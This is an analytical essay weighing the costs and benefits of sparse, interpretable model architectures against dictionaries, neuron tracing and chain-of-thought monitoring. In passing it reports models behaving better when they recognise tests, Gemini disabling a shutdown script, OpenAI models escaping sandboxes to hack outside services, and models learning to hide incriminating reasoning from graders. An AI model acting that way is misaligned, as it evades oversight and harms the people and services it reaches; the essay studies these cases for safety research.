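Oldfield and colleagues replaced layers in four models with up to 3 billion parameters, training each replacement on 480 million tokens. With the same number of active units and about as many parameters, a Mixture of Decoders always raised the model's loss less than a transcoder did. Its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Its individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting concepts such as news topics, and at steering the text the model wrote. The experiments appear to replace one layer at a time, so they don't show how errors would accumulate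 if a developer replaced every layer.

The gain in accuracy comes partly from leaving more of the layer unexplained. A researcher can see that an expert for sports news is active, but the expert rescales a vector calculated from dense, possibly polysemantic neurons. The layers also tended to learn one shared expert that applies a common transformation to all tokens. This shared expert resembles the remainder in Guide Labs' models, where information can bypass the labelled concepts. Oldfield and colleagues were able to train layers without a shared expert, though these performed slightly worse.

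Using these layers in production would also bring back an interpretability tax. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the replacement for one GPT-2 MLP needs about 21 million multiplications per token, compared with 4.7 million for the original, mostly because the gate has to score every expert. If MLPs account for 80% of a model's arithmetic, replacing all of them would multiply its total arithmetic by about 3.8, which is a large increase for a commercial service. A developer could avoid this by using the replacement only for analysis, but then the explanation would again describe an approximation of the deployed model.

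### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

If researchers could trace a model's own neurons, they wouldn't need to train a dictionary or tolerate its reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this approach on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does".

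The study traced neurons directly after the activation function, while earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where each neuron's contribution is mixed with the others. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The study also used a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's importance. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons preserved nearly all of its preference for the right verb when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to average values. The circuit was about as small as those made from autoencoder features.

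The study then repeated Anthropic's experiment on state capitals. For the question about Dallas, it found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

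This is good evidence that researchers can find useful circuits in a dense model without a dictionary, but the circuits are still hard to read. Preserving 80% of the model's preference on the verb task took about 100,000 connections. The automatic descriptions can also be odd, such as one about words ending in "un" for a neuron that helped produce "Austin". The test also relies on mean ablation, so it shares a weakness of OpenAI's pruning method.

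The result also raises the standard for both dictionaries and sparse architectures. A dictionary isn't worth training if the circuits it finds are no smaller or clearer than circuits made of the model's own neurons. Advocates of sparse architectures should compare them with the best method for tracing circuits through a dense model's neurons.

### Which flaws a sparse architecture would avoid

| | Dictionary for a finished model | Mixture of Decoders | Weight-sparse model |
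|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Approximates the model and leaves an error | Smaller error, but contains dense neurons | Exposes the model's own weights, but pruned circuits can mislead |
| Coverage | Millions of features, with an unknown share missing | Individual layers in models of up to 3 billion parameters | Every weight is visible, but most nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed a strict test of meaning |
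| Cost per model | Perhaps $11 million for 100 layers of a large model | 480 million training tokens per layer, and about 3.8 times the arithmetic if deployed | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model |
| Who pays | The research team | The research team, and users if deployed | The developer, and users if deployed |
| Covers the production model | Yes, approximately | Yes, approximately, or directly if deployed | Only if deployed, or indirectly through bridges |

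A weight-sparse model avoids reconstruction error because researchers study the model itself. Gao and colleagues, who built OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, object to dictionaries mainly because of this error. They argue that dictionary circuits look simple because they hide complex computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's mechanism. Researchers who use a bridge to connect a weight-sparse model to a dense one no longer avoid reconstruction error.

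A sparse model also makes some misleading experiments less likely. The example with three entries depended on a direction that mixed an ignored entry with an idle one. A researcher who changes one neuron at a time can't make that mistake. But a procedure that removes many neurons at once can still create a mechanism the model doesn't use, as the nonsense task in the replication of OpenAI's work showed.

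We have much less reason to expect sparse architectures to avoid splitting and absorption. Any training method that rewards using few units also favors combining features that often occur together. OpenAI's models limit activations only mildly, which may reduce this pressure. But they also limit connections, and a neuron that handles two related features needs fewer connections than two separate neurons. Small circuits don't rule out these problems, so researchers would have to look for cases where a neuron with a clear meaning fails to fire when it should.

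The ACL survey of built-in interpretability by Gao and colleagues treats the two approaches as complementary. Post hoc tools can test whether a design is as interpretable as claimed. For example, a sparse autoencoder might find features that SoLU's visible neurons don't reveal. Built-in structure can also make post hoc explanations more faithful. The survey also notes that researchers have tested most interpretable architectures only at small or moderate scales, so post hoc methods are currently the only ones available for the most capable models.

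A fair comparison would begin with a dense model and a weight-sparse model that have the same loss on the same text. Researchers would trace the dense model once through its neurons and once through a good dictionary, counting the error nodes, and trace the sparse model through its own weights. OpenAI's 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from comparing a sparse model with pruned neurons in a dense one, so it doesn't show how a sparse model compares with a dictionary. The MoE-X experiment compared built-in sparsity with an autoencoder, but it scored descriptions of single units, and the models did not have matched losses. Because circuit size alone wouldn't be enough to decide the question, researchers should also use each explanation to predict new mistakes and then test the unmodified models, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did with long lists of brackets.

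## How to argue for paying the tax, and how to judge the argument

Nobody has yet run that comparison, so anyone who asks a developer to pay for a sparse architecture has to argue from incomplete evidence. The argument has four premises:

1. Better understanding of a model lowers the risk that it will cause serious harm.
2. The architecture provides understanding that other tools don't.
3. Much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.
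4. The tax is smaller than the benefit.

If developers received the whole benefit of interpretability, they would pay the tax out of self-interest and nobody would have to ask them to. The case for asking them also fails if understanding a model doesn't lower risk, if other tools provide as much understanding for a lower tax, or if the tax is too high.

### Whether understanding a model makes it safer

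To show that understanding lowers risk, an advocate needs cases in which what researchers learned from a model's internals led a developer to make a safer decision. Such cases are rare. In a position paper on making interpretability useful, Hadas Orgad and colleagues write that people often see the field as lacking practical impact, such as informing changes to models.

One case that comes close is Anthropic's discovery that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that suppressing this recognition raised the model's rate of misbehavior from 0% to about 8%. But Claude was an ordinary production model, so the case supports interpretability in general and not a change of architecture.

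Developers can also lower risk without understanding a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards: monitoring what a model does, training it to behave well, and limiting what it can reach. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, can contain a model that nobody understands. But sandboxes can fail. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. An advocate can therefore reasonably want another safeguard, but should count only the risk that would remain after the existing ones.

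Understanding may not be enough either. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said in a 2025 interview that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him saying that he sees no realistic world where interpretability gives the robust guarantees some people want. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises a more modest hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps.

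Whether partial understanding is good enough depends on what it is used for. Suppose a dangerous plan involves five concepts, and a tool has an independent 80% chance of detecting each one. The tool is excellent for raising an alarm, because it will detect at least one concept 99.97% of the time. But it will detect all five only 33% of the time, which is poor for proving that a model has no such plan. If the model represents the whole plan in a way the tool can't read, the chances aren't independent and even the alarm may fail. Advocates often justify sparse architectures by the hope of explaining a model completely, but most nonzero weights in OpenAI's weight-sparse model still failed a strict test of meaning.

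### Whether the architecture adds anything

DeepMind's 2025 post poses the hardest challenge to the claim that an architecture would add something. The team gave up on almost completely reverse-engineering networks, which it said still felt far out of reach. It now tries the simplest method first and judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it later thought it would have learned faster by testing them on proxy tasks than by measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations.

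One of its examples is Gemini 2.5 Pro solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The instructions warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers didn't need to examine any neurons to investigate. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied.

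An inefficient architecture has to beat both dictionaries and methods like these. The DeepMind team also demands a stronger justification for research on toy models and very small language models, because these models may have quirks that don't generalise to frontier models. The same concern applies to OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. But the post is advice about how researchers should spend their time, and the team didn't test sparse architectures. The team also says that work on new architectures needs longer than the usual two weeks or so before researchers look for signs of success.

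*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind post, objects that interpretability researchers take on extra burdens that competing methods avoid. The work that survives is the work that beat simpler methods, which may not be the work that produced understanding. A commenter on the post adds that nobody can say in advance how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful. These are good reasons to fund some research without a promised application, but weaker reasons to change a commercial model, because a developer can fairly ask for a result before spending tens of millions of dollars.

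The DeepMind post describes a test that could satisfy both sides. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second team tries to discover it. To test an architecture, researchers could plant the same goals in a sparse model and a dense model with equal loss, then give each investigating team the same number of hours. The team with the dense model should be free to use dictionaries, probes and the chain of thought. If the true success rates were 50% for the dense model and 75% for the sparse one, researchers would need about 58 attempts with each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That would take a lot of skilled labour but cost far less than a frontier training run.

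The chain of thought is the hardest alternative for an advocate of sparse architectures to argue against, because reasoning models already produce it and anyone can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI also worries that this advantage may be fragile, since changes in training or scale could make the written reasoning less informative. An advocate can therefore present a sparse architecture as a backup in case the chain of thought stops being useful for monitoring. Developers would need to start before that happens, because designing and scaling a new architecture takes years.

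### The break-even rule

Let p₀ be the probability of a serious harm without the architecture, p₁ the probability with it, and L the loss if the harm happens. The tax is worth paying if

tax < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

Take a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion and an interpretability tax of 5%, or $50 million:

| Loss if the harm happens | Fall in probability that justifies $50 million |
|---|---|
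| $10 billion | 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) |
| $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points (1 in 2,000) |
| $1 trillion | 0.005 percentage points (1 in 20,000) |

These falls in the probability of harm look small enough to accept without evidence, so it helps to break them into parts. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause the harm, a 50% chance that existing tools miss it, a 10% chance that the sparse architecture then reveals it, and a 50% chance that the developer acts in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% fall in the probability of harm. If the loss would be $100 billion, the benefit is $50 million, which equals the tax. Only the 10% depends on the architecture, and nobody has measured it.

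Misleading explanations can cancel the benefit. In the same example, existing tools catch the flaw in the other half of cases, which is 1% of the total. Suppose the developer would normally act in time on half of those warnings, but ignores one in ten of that half because an explanation makes the model look harmless. The probability of harm rises by 1% × 50% × 10%, which is also 0.05%. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue for building interpretability into architectures but warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing explanation fails under scrutiny and gives auditors false confidence.

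The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If a $100 billion harm would cost the developer only $5 billion in compensation and lost sales, the probability of that harm must fall by one percentage point to justify a $50 million tax to the developer. A fall of 0.2 points would be worth $200 million to everyone together but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer would refuse a tax that is worth paying. This is why developers are asked to look beyond their own interest, or someone else is made to pay.

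Developers might gain more than this suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that organisations will hesitate to use opaque systems in high-stakes work, so interpretability could bring in customers. If so, less of the benefit goes to outsiders, but the developer has a stronger reason to agree. An advocate could test this by asking large customers what they would pay for interpretability.

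Training is only part of the cost. Suppose the developer also expects to spend $3 billion on serving the model, and the new design makes each query 5% more expensive. Suppose too that preparing the design delays release by six weeks, and that each week costs $50 million in profit:

| Costs included | Total | Fall in probability needed if the loss is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $50 million | 0.05 points |
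| Training and serving | $200 million | 0.2 points |
| Training, serving and delay | $500 million | 0.5 points |

If delay leads customers to move to a competitor, the developer's lost profit is mostly the competitor's gain, so the loss matters much less to society than to the developer. But those customers may be using a less safe model. If a tenth of usage moves, the architecture protects only the other nine-tenths. Adopting the architecture alone therefore raises the developer's cost and lowers the public benefit, and both effects would shrink if competitors adopted the same standard.

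With a 100-fold increase in cost, OpenAI's kind of weight sparsity would add $99 billion to the $1 billion run. Under the rule, avoiding a $100 billion loss would justify that only if the architecture cut the probability of the loss from nearly one to nearly zero. No honest estimate will support that, so advocates of weight sparsity should ask for something smaller than a flagship model.

A request can pass the rule and still be a poor use of money. Someone who believes that L includes human extinction can use the rule to justify almost any tax. It is more useful to compare the request with other safety work that would cost the same. By the earlier estimate, $50 million would pay for more than four sets of dictionaries covering 100 layers of a large model. It might also pay for better sandboxes or many more tests.

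### What to ask for and who would pay

An advocate can ask for much less than a change to every frontier model.

| Request | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use the design in a flagship model | The developer, and customers through higher prices | A tax of a few percent |
| Train a research model | The developer's research budget or a public funder | Findings that carry over to ordinary models |
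| Use a small model in a high-stakes role | Whoever operates it | A task that a weak model can do |
| Make a finished model sparse | The developer, for an extra stage of training | Useful understanding from a partly sparse model |
| Prefer interpretable models in procurement | The buyer, or taxpayers if it is a government | A way to rank interpretability |
| Set a common industry standard | All participating developers and their customers | A way to check compliance |

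Asking a developer to build its flagship model with an interpretable architecture is "a tough sell", as Anthropic's SoLU team put it, and makes sense only for designs with a small measured tax. Adding ReLU to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model is a better candidate than weight sparsity. Even for that design, the developer would first need evidence from models much larger than MoE-X.

A research model has no users, so the only costs are training and studying it. The earlier estimate for a readable GPT-3 was $44 million to $440 million. The low end is comparable to a 5% tax on one frontier training run, and the knowledge might apply to many later models. But if sparse and dense models turn out to work differently, the research will explain only a model that nobody uses.

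The extra cost of a weight-sparse model can be hard to justify even in high-stakes roles that seem to suit small models, such as checking payments or approving another model's actions. Suppose a bank spends $20,000 a year to run a dense payment checker, and a weight-sparse one costs 100 times as much. The extra $1.98 million is worth paying only if the sparse checker cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million mistake by at least about four percentage points. A conventional program with explicit rules might do as well for less. The best opportunities are probably jobs too messy for explicit rules but simple enough for a very small model.

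Making a finished model sparse is an easy experiment to approve. Developers can do it to a copy of an existing model, as Draye and colleagues showed for attention, so they still have the original if the result is disappointing. They can also agree to study a sparse version without deciding whether to release it.

Procurement moves the cost of interpretability to a buyer who wants it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that US agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work and count the lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one costs $10.5 million. If the agency expects hidden faults to cost it $1 million with the opaque system and $300,000 with the interpretable one, the interpretable system has the lower total cost, $10.8 million compared with $11 million.

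The $1 million and the $300,000 are hard to estimate. The memo acknowledges that agencies would need a ranking of interpretability, that defining one is currently hard, and that standard metrics may be premature. An agency that rewarded sparsity itself would encourage developers to add zeros whether or not this made their models more interpretable. It would do better to reward success on a task such as finding hidden goals. The memo also suggests tax credits, a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, and a government role as first customer. Taxpayers would fund all of these, though under a purchase promise they would pay nothing if no product qualified.

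Sengupta and colleagues hope that insurers and certifiers will create demand too, but insurance probably can't pay for a frontier model's tax. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion and the architecture cuts the chance of a claim for the full amount by 0.05 percentage points, the insurer would save an expected $500,000. Losses above the policy limit, which matter most to the independent case, wouldn't affect the premium.

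Developers can address the disadvantage of acting alone by making a shared commitment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. They propose capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, and want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a related limit days earlier. Developers would agree not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

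Such a limit would change the case for interpretable architectures, although the proposal doesn't mention them. Without a limit, a developer who pays a 5% tax competes with rivals who spend the same money on a better model. A limit makes everyone stop at the same loss, so the developer with the interpretable model can catch up by spending 5% more. If interpretability also helped to meet the monitoring condition, it would have direct commercial value, because the developer could be first to continue past the limit.

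No other developer appears to have accepted the proposal, and perplexity is hard to compare across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could stay under the perplexity limit while its models became more capable in other ways.

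### Safety costs that developers accepted in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a leading developer will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause was partial. Fortune reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

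In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. An 11-day delay would cost about $79 million at the made-up rate of $50 million a week used above, which is more than the hypothetical training tax. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases.

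These decisions were easier to accept than a change of architecture would be. OpenAI was responding to incidents that outsiders knew about. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and the models were just as capable when training resumed. An interpretability tax would apply to every query for as long as people used the model, and the developer would have to accept it before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that developers will give up capability before a scare, though they are good evidence that developers will give up time after one.

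OpenAI's monitoring overhead looks more like an interpretability tax. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors, four times the 5% in the example. So a developer might accept a recurring overhead of this size. But OpenAI can adjust or remove the monitors at any time, and they work with its existing models. If the monitors succeed, they could even weaken the case for a new architecture by showing that developers can use a dense model's internals without fully understanding them.

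The precedent closest in purpose is an OpenAI guideline about the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, automated graders read a model's attempts and help decide its rewards. A grader that sees the reasoning might reward reasoning that looks good, and the model could learn to leave out incriminating steps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports the guideline, which says that automated graders should not see the reasoning. To keep the model readable, developers who follow it give up information that could help them train the model. Adopting an interpretable architecture requires the same kind of sacrifice.

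The guideline probably imposes a much smaller tax, since it changes only what a grader reads, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an estimate of its effect on performance. The company also failed to apply it consistently. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor them, and the reviewer mostly agreed. A sparse architecture has the advantage that a developer can't accidentally abandon it partway through training, and an auditor with access to the weights can check the sparsity by counting the zeros.

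In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. InfoCom reports that later that year Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any security incident. Anthropic thus accepted a specific delay after refusing to promise an unlimited one. Advocates should expect the same attitude towards architecture and ask for a defined experiment with a fixed budget, because a promise to adopt an interpretable design "when the technology is ready" would be easy to make and easy to abandon under competition.

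An advocate could present the request through new review procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. If such a case has a gap that only better understanding can fill, the developer has a practical reason to pay for that understanding. In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Those assessors will learn where existing tools fall short on real frontier models, which is the evidence an advocate most needs to support an architecture proposal.

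### A checklist for a proposal

A developer, funder or regulator can ask for the following before agreeing to pay:

1. **The change.** Specify the kind of sparsity, the layers it affects and the share of units or weights that stay active. "A sparse model" is too vague to cost.
2. **The decision.** Name a decision that the new understanding could alter, such as whether to release a model that may have a hidden goal.
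3. **The competition.** Test the architecture against prompting, the chain of thought, linear probes, a good dictionary and neuron tracing on that decision, with equal time for each.
4. **The tax.** Report the extra compute at equal loss for at least three model sizes, with training and serving separate, and tune the dense baseline just as carefully.
5. **The quality of the explanations.** Examine weak activations as well as strong ones, and use the explanations to predict mistakes in the complete model.
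6. **The break-even point.** Give a range for each probability and for the loss, and include the chance that a misleading explanation makes a decision worse.
7. **The alternatives.** Say what else the same money would buy for safety.
8. **The payer.** Show how much of the cost falls on the developer, its customers and the public, and how the result changes if competitors don't follow.
9. **The stopping rule.** State in advance which result would end the project. For example, a team could stop if the tax more than doubles between two model sizes, or if investigators find hidden goals no more often than they do in the dense model.

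Few existing proposals would pass the whole list. A request to change a flagship model should have to pass it, but not a request for a small research project, whose purpose may be to measure the tax or run the comparison.

### Relying on efficiency, arguing independently or doing both

Suppose a dense model costs $3 billion to serve, the fastest sparse model costs $2.4 billion, and a more readable sparse model costs $2.5 billion. All three perform equally well.

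If advocates rely on efficiency, the developer will choose the fastest model. This approach takes no effort or political capital, but advocates get readable units only if the fastest model happens to have them. They also have no argument ready when a faster, less readable design appears.

An advocate who argues independently of efficiency gains has to justify why the developer should spend $100 million more on the readable model than on the fastest design. Comparing the readable model only with the dense model and claiming a $500 million saving would be misleading, because the fastest design saves more. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the readable model has to lower the probability of that loss by at least 0.1 percentage points to justify its extra cost.

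Doing both means letting competition drive adoption of the sparse design and using the independent case to argue for the remaining $100 million. This is the best strategy where a commercially popular design is close to a readable one, as with mixture-of-experts models, because the request is small and the developer already has the engineering in place. An advocate who leads with savings invites the developer to judge the design by savings alone, and developers who judged ReLU on performance dropped it for a small gain. The advocate is safer stating the safety benefit first and treating any saving as a reduction in the tax.

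Weight sparsity doesn't make models more efficient on current hardware, so its advocates have to argue for it on other grounds. For now, they can more easily justify a research model with a fixed budget than any change to the models people use.
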